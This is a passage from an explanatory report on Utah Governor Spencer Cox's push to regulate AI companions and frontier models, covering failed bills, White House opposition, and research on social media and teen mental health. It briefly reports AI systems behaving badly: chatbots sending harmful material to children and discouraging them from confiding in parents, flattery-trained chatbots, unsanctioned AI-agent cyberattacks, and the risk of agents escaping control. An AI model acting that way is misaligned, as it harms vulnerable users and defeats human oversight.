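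If Cox had signed the bill, it would likely have faced a court challenge. Its definition depends partly on whether a chatbot talks about feelings and asks social questions, so the industry could have made the same argument that persuaded Judge Shelby to block the 2024 social media law.

### The safety plan bill, H.B. 286

Fiefia's other bill, H.B. 286, applied to the companies that build the most advanced models. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have made them publish plans for public safety and child protection, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report safety incidents to the state's AI office. It would also have given legal protection to employees who raised concerns. Deseret News (2026) reported that the penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

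The bill covered only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* calls it "fairly light-touch" and says it mostly followed a California law on catastrophic risks. Fiefia's main addition was the child protection plan, in which a company would explain how it meant to prevent harms such as severe emotional distress or encouragement of self-harm.

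A House committee approved H.B. 286 unanimously in late January. On 12 February the White House sent legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the memo public three days later. Mike McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had national security concerns but didn't explain them.

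The memo probably wasn't the only reason the bill failed. House leaders had already canceled a floor vote at the start of February because of unresolved questions. Fiefia said he had dealt with the White House at every stage, so its pressure may have started before the memo, but some legislators had their own objections. Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore said it would regulate the underlying technology, and that it was better to protect children in the products built on that technology. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, said companies would find it very difficult to meet the bill's requirements on top of those in California and New York.

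Cullimore's objection is close to the distinction Cox draws between developing AI and using it on children. Fiefia replied that the bill wouldn't interfere with development, because companies only had to say how they would keep people safe and report what went wrong. He was right that publishing a plan doesn't dictate how a company trains its model. But a duty to assess catastrophic risks falls on the developer whether or not a child ever uses the product. The child protection plans fit Cox's distinction much better, and lawmakers could have kept those and dropped the rest.

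In late February, parents from the group ParentsRISE! wrote to Cox and the legislature's leaders, asking them to revive H.B. 286, which they called "the bare minimum." Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Utah, sent the letter, and eight other parents signed it. Her son Mason died by suicide in 2022, after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about suicide. The parents said they had learned what happens when such bills die. "We are watching the same deadly cycle begin again," they wrote. Cox had made the same argument about social media, but he had not publicly endorsed the bill. Neither Cabrera nor Deseret News reported a reply from him.

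Cox had spoken about the dispute on 19 February, at a Politico event in Washington. He called it "preposterous" for the federal government to tell Utah to back off, and said regulation should be left to the states. He added that "the Supreme Court is going to back me up" if he acted against sexualized chatbots for children. In his reported remarks, he defended Utah's right to pass a law like H.B. 286 but did not say it should pass that bill.

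Cox's confidence about the Supreme Court is reasonable for sexual material, since in 2025 the justices upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages. It is less reasonable for a chatbot that is merely affectionate, and neither case is much of a guide to how the court would treat safety plans.

Schultz said on 2 March that H.B. 286 would probably not get a floor vote, and UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) confirmed after the session that it had stalled. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the Senate, but reports from the time say it stalled in the House. After his bill failed, Fiefia unseated a state senator and is moving to the Senate.

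### One national rule or fifty

The White House had been trying to limit state AI laws since 2025. That spring, the US House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate's version instead offered $500 million in infrastructure grants to states that paused enforcement. Cox warned in June that the bill could undo Utah's AI laws, Deseret News reported. Congress dropped the ban, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws he considered burdensome. The order made an exception for child safety.

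The administration argues that companies can't innovate if every state writes its own rules, and that the country needs fast progress to stay ahead of China. The newsletter Model Republic quoted David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warning of "50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on small startups. Sacks also promised not to oppose laws for "kid safety".

The argument is strongest when states make conflicting demands on a single model, because a company can't easily train fifty versions. It is much weaker for timed reminders, which a company can set differently for each state. It also applies poorly to H.B. 286, which exempted small startups and largely repeated what California already required. Sacks's promise on child safety might have spared the bill's child protection plans, but the bill also dealt with catastrophic risks, and the memo doesn't distinguish between the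 two.

Cox told the December summit that he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill. "But if it is not going to function, then the states must act," he said, as Cabrera reported. So he is open to a national rule but opposes stopping the states before there is one. Other Republicans agree with him. In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object to the pressure on Utah, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

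US Senator John Curtis of Utah has since proposed something close to what Cox says he would prefer. On 23 June 2026, Curtis and the California Democrat Adam Schiff announced the SAFE KIDS Act, a national framework for chatbots and children. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) says the bill covers safety, privacy and tools for parents.

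### Since the bills failed

Even without a new law, Utah can sue AI companies under its consumer protection law, as it has done over Snapchat's chatbot. But it was not among the eight states that filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts on 14 October 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

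OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, and that teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. Even with an average that low, a small number could be using it for hours, and Cox worries about those teenagers. The suits also concern a general assistant, which H.B. 438 would probably not have covered.

Cox has made newer proposals on AI, but none appears to be about companions. His September letter to Congress was about the most advanced models. On 6 October he signed an executive order on how state agencies use AI. The order, described in KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*, requires agencies to train their staff, guard against cyberattacks and have a person review automated decisions that affect someone's rights. It applies the two pro-human principles to the state's own software, not to the chatbots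 that companies offer children.

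## How far does the evidence support the comparison?

Researchers have fairly good evidence that heavy social media use makes some teenagers more depressed. Most measured effects are small, though, and researchers still disagree about whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression that began in the early 2010s. They know much less about AI companions. Many teenagers have tried one, and lawsuits describe terrible individual cases, but hardly anyone has measured how companions affect minors over time. Cox made his September 2026 proposals because he feared that people could lose control of the most advanced AI, so the proposals don't depend on either body of research.

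### Did social media harm children?

Jonathan Haidt, who wrote the foreword to Cox's book, and his colleague Zachary Rausch make the causal case in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026). They separate two claims that Cox tends to treat as one. The first is that social media is unsafe for the teenagers who use it now, and the second is that its spread caused the rise in depression and anxiety across whole countries. They argue for both but admit that the second is harder to establish, since a survey or experiment run today can't settle what happened more than a decade ago. Cox needs only the first claim to justify rules, but he needs the second to say that the companies destroyed a generation.

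Some of the harms are direct, such as bullying, sexual blackmail and contact with predators. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience these every year. The dispute among researchers is mostly about depression and anxiety.

One study they rely on covered 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. The study compared children at a single point in time, so the difference may arise because depressed children spend longer online.

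Following the same children for years helps with this problem. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne to compare social media use at ages 12 to 18 with mental health a year later. After adjusting for earlier depression, bullying, sleep, parental support and other factors, it found 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 teenagers among those who used social media for over two hours a day than among those who used it for under an hour (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The relative risk was 1.29, which implies rates of roughly 28 and 22 in 100. For girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was 10.8 in 100, with a wide interval of 2.7 to 18.9.

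Vijayakumar and colleagues call the overall increase small. But if it is causal, and 100,000 teenagers cut their use from over two hours to under one, about 6,300 fewer of them would have high symptoms the next year. The study gives less support to Cox's claims about suicide, because it found no clear pattern for self-harm and its sample was too small to show much about suicide itself.

Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, tracked 11,876 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10, comparing each child with their own usual level. After the first year, a child whose social media use was one standard deviation above their norm had depressive symptoms 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations above their norm a year later. Higher symptoms didn't predict more use later, which counts against the idea that depression explains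 the link. But children who were consistently heavy users were no more depressed overall than the others. Nagata and colleagues also cite an Australian study that found no effect in either direction, and a Dutch one in which problematic use predicted worse mental health but the amount of use did not.

Experiments are better at showing cause. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants. People who cut back or quit had fewer depressive symptoms than people who didn't, by a quarter of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). At that size, about 60% of those who cut back or quit would do better than the average person who didn't. But participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. Temporary breaks also can't show how years of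 use affect a child.

These trials could also understate the effect of a rule for all children, because someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but were willing to pay to quit if most of their campus quit too.

Skeptics often cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation between social media use and overall well-being (*r* = 0.01). Haidt and Rausch reply that this measure mixes depression with things like social well-being. The same meta-analysis found correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. A correlation of 0.13 is modest, since differences in use would account for less than 2% of the variation in depression (0.13² ≈ 0.017). But an average across all teenagers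 can be that low even if the heaviest users face a much higher risk, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much these numbers matter.

Other researchers think the amount of use is the wrong thing to measure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* found that young adolescents' social media use did not predict rising depressive symptoms, but their emotional reactions to people who seemed better off did. Belonging at school may also matter more than social media use. The World Happiness Report (2026), which includes Haidt and Rausch's chapter, compares moving from low to high belonging at school with moving from high to low social media use. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction from belonging is four times as large.

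Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge the evidence on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil trial. They argue that wrongly restricting social media would only make children wait a few years for an account, while wrongly leaving it alone would harm millions. The Utah residents who sued over the state's laws would dispute that the wait does so little harm. But on the civil standard, Cox's claim that social media harmed children holds up. Judge Shelby had to apply a far stricter standard when he blocked Utah's 2024 law, so he and Cox could reach different conclusions from much the same research.

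### What company documents can show

Haidt and Rausch also quote at length from internal company documents, which are the best evidence for Cox's charge that the companies knew. A TikTok research group wrote that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects". In a chat between two Meta researchers, one called Instagram a drug and added, "We're basically pushers".

An employee can be right that a product is risky without knowing how many children it harms. A warning in a memo that an app disrupts sleep could be accurate whether the app keeps 2% or 40% of its teenage users awake. Even the TikTok researchers reported only a correlation. Lawyers and whistleblowers also chose which documents the public would see and had little reason to pick reassuring ones.

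Meta's internal surveys don't all measure the same thing. In one study, about a third of teenage girls felt that Instagram had worsened their problems with body image, and 22% felt that it had helped. The girls were reporting what they believed Instagram had done to them, and Meta had no matching group of girls who had never used it to compare them with. Meta also surveyed more than 1,000 clinicians, and 81% said social media worsened their patients' anxiety disorders, but clinicians mostly see young people who are already unwell.

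Surveys are much better at counting events, because people know what happened to them, so no control group is needed. Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower, surveyed more than 200,000 Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

The documents are weaker evidence for Cox's claim that the companies acted "intentionally". One email to Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, gave the overall goal as "total teen time spent". The email shows that Meta meant to capture teenagers' time, but not that it meant to make them ill.

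### Do AI companions endanger minors?

The most widely quoted figure on teenagers and AI companions is that 72% have used one. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the report in April and May 2025. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters for personal conversation. It mentioned apps built for this, such as Character.AI and Replika, but teenagers could also count a general assistant like ChatGPT if they used it that way.

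The 72% includes anyone who had tried a companion. About half of the teenagers (52%) used one at least a few times a month, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, which is closer to the use that worries Cox. The definition of a companion was also broader than the one in H.B. 438, the failed Utah bill on companions, so 72% isn't the share of teenagers who had used chatbots the bill would have covered.

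*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) cites a finding that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice. Alex Ambrose is a policy analyst at ITIF, the think tank that considers many chatbot bills overregulation. The finding is also a count of users. Some may get bad advice, and others may get help they couldn't find or afford elsewhere.

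The individual cases are much more alarming. Ambrose points to several legal cases in which children saw sexual, violent or suicidal material from chatbots, and some of the children killed or badly injured themselves. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots was falsely labeled a licensed mental health professional. If the families' transcripts are genuine, they show that a chatbot can respond dangerously to a child in distress, but not how often that happens or what the child would have done without the chatbot.

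McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between questions of intermediate risk. The companies have since replaced those models. The study also tested single questions to general-purpose assistants, while the families' lawsuits tend to describe months of conversation.

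The best-known experiment on loneliness and dependence involved adults. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more, and socialized less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how long anyone used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, at least in the short term.

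None of this shows what happens to a 13-year-old who confides in an AI companion every night for two years. Ambrose considers the effects under-researched and wants Congress to fund studies of children. Cox wants to restrict both sexualized chatbots and addictive companions, and the gap matters more for the companions, because the case for restricting them depends on the effects of long-term use. A state can object to a company sending sexual messages to a child without first proving that the messages cause depression.

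### How alike are the two technologies?

| | Social media feed | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Mostly advertising, which rewards time spent | Subscriptions, advertising or both |
| Personalization | Selects posts by predicting attention | Writes replies using what the child has told it |
| Who produces the content | Mostly other users | The company's own model |
| Main uses | Entertainment, news and keeping up with friends | Company, role-play and advice; general assistants also help with schoolwork |

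The third row supports Cox's case. Section 230 generally protects a social media company when someone else made the harmful video, but a company whose own model writes a harmful message to a child has a much weaker claim to that protection.

Because of the same difference, much of the evidence against social media doesn't apply to companions. Béjar's figure concerns advances from other people, who are also behind the sexual blackmail on Snapchat, of which Snap employees counted about 10,000 user reports a month in 2022. A child talking to a companion isn't meeting strangers, comparing her body with her classmates', or waiting for them to like her photo. If comparison is what makes social media depressing, companions may be safer in that respect.

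Children also don't have the social reason to keep using AI companions that the college students described for social media. A girl who leaves Instagram may miss her friends' plans, but her friends may not notice if she gives up a companion. Her parents can therefore say no without cutting her off from anyone, which weakens the case for a rule that covers all children.

Flattery is a risk particular to companions. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred chatbots that told them what they wanted to hear, even when the advice was bad. Ambrose argues that because people like flattery, it shouldn't be banned. But Cox objects to social media giving people more of what they respond to, and a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval could make the same mistake.

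### Two objections

OpenAI rejects the comparison. "AI is not social media," Lauren Jonas, its head of youth well-being, said in Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026). She argued that teenagers mainly use OpenAI's tools for schoolwork. The company thinks teenagers will be less prepared for adult life if they don't practice with AI while young. It offers safeguards such as reminders to take breaks and time limits set by parents.

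She is right about the difference in usefulness. It is a good argument against keeping teenagers off general assistants altogether, which Cox hasn't proposed, but a weaker one against safeguards. A teenager can start with homework and move on to private troubles in the same app, as Adam Raine did before his suicide. Cox replies that social media companies also asked for trust, and that governments were wrong to give it. Jonas partly accepts his lesson, saying OpenAI wants "to avoid the mistakes that were made before us". But as Semafor pointed out, the company's protections work only if teenagers give their real ages and connect a parent's account, and they have little reason to do either.

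ITIF objects to the laws. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many of them copy social media rules that don't work, such as age verification, content restrictions and bans. Children get around bans, age checks make adults give up privacy, and most people ignore warning labels. Ambrose also rejects the comparison with tobacco, because research doesn't show that chatbots or social media do harm on a similar scale.

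This is a fair criticism of Cox. Deseret News reported that in December 2025 he offered Utah's social media laws as a template for AI rules. Courts had already blocked one of those laws. Utah never got to enforce its main restrictions, so its record can't show whether such rules protect children. Cox answers the tobacco point by saying that the companies designed their products to be addictive. A better answer is that a product can be much less dangerous than cigarettes and still need safety rules.

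Ambrose also agrees with Utah more than the objection suggests. The report recommends parental controls and referrals to crisis services, both of which were in H.B. 438, and says recent deaths show a clear need for effective regulation. It twice praises H.B. 452, the mental health chatbot law that Cox signed, for involving licensed therapists in development and for requiring companies to disclose advertising. That law dealt with a specific risk of chatbots and drew little from Utah's social media rules.

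### Where the comparison stops

On 13 September 2026, Cox told *Face the Nation* that the federal government should play "a much bigger role" in AI, according to CBS News. He cited unsanctioned cyberattacks by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models. He also said that "the possibility of an existential event happening is growing", and much faster than anyone had projected (KYMA, *Utah governor on AI, mail-in ballots, gas prices and national debt*, 2026), but he did not want a moratorium.

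The next day he published an open letter asking Congress for a national framework for the most advanced models. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* lists the letter's main demands as mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluation of models, and a block on selling necessary components to China. Cox also urged the leading AI companies to make sure "model capability does not outpace controllability".

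In news reports of the letter and interview, Cox argues from the danger of losing control of AI, and social media doesn't come up. The letter is indirectly connected to social media because he asked other states to promote "pro-human AI", an initiative that Utah's officials base on the state's experience with social media. But Congress can't use studies of depressed teenagers to judge whether an AI agent might escape its operators' control. The companies also behaved differently. Cox accuses social media executives of hiding what they knew, whereas by mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind were publicly calling for a global slowdown in AI development.

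The letter also went further than Cox had gone before. In June 2025 he defended Utah's approach by saying it didn't tell companies how to develop their models, according to Deseret News, and he repeated the point that December. Independent evaluation applies to a developer whether or not a child ever uses its model. Cox could say that an evaluator only tests the model and leaves the company to decide how to build it. Doug Fiefia had made much the same defense of H.B. 286, his failed bill with some of the same provisions.

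Controllability is harder to fit with his earlier position. If a company can't make a model controllable, it would have to delay the model or limit what it can do, and both are decisions about development. Cox urged companies to make their models controllable but didn't ask Congress to require it. He seemed aware that his position was changing. "I think our thinking on this is kind of moving for sure," he said in the interview.

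He has since backed a similar plan with other governors. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that a National Governors Association council led by Cox and three others published its principles on 22 November. The council calls for independent safety reviews, incident reporting, and safeguards that match "credible, evidence-based risks". It wants the federal government to handle national risks and states to protect their residents. Matching safeguards to evidence is sensible, but it is in tension with Cox's argument that governments should act on children's use of AI companions before the evidence is complete.
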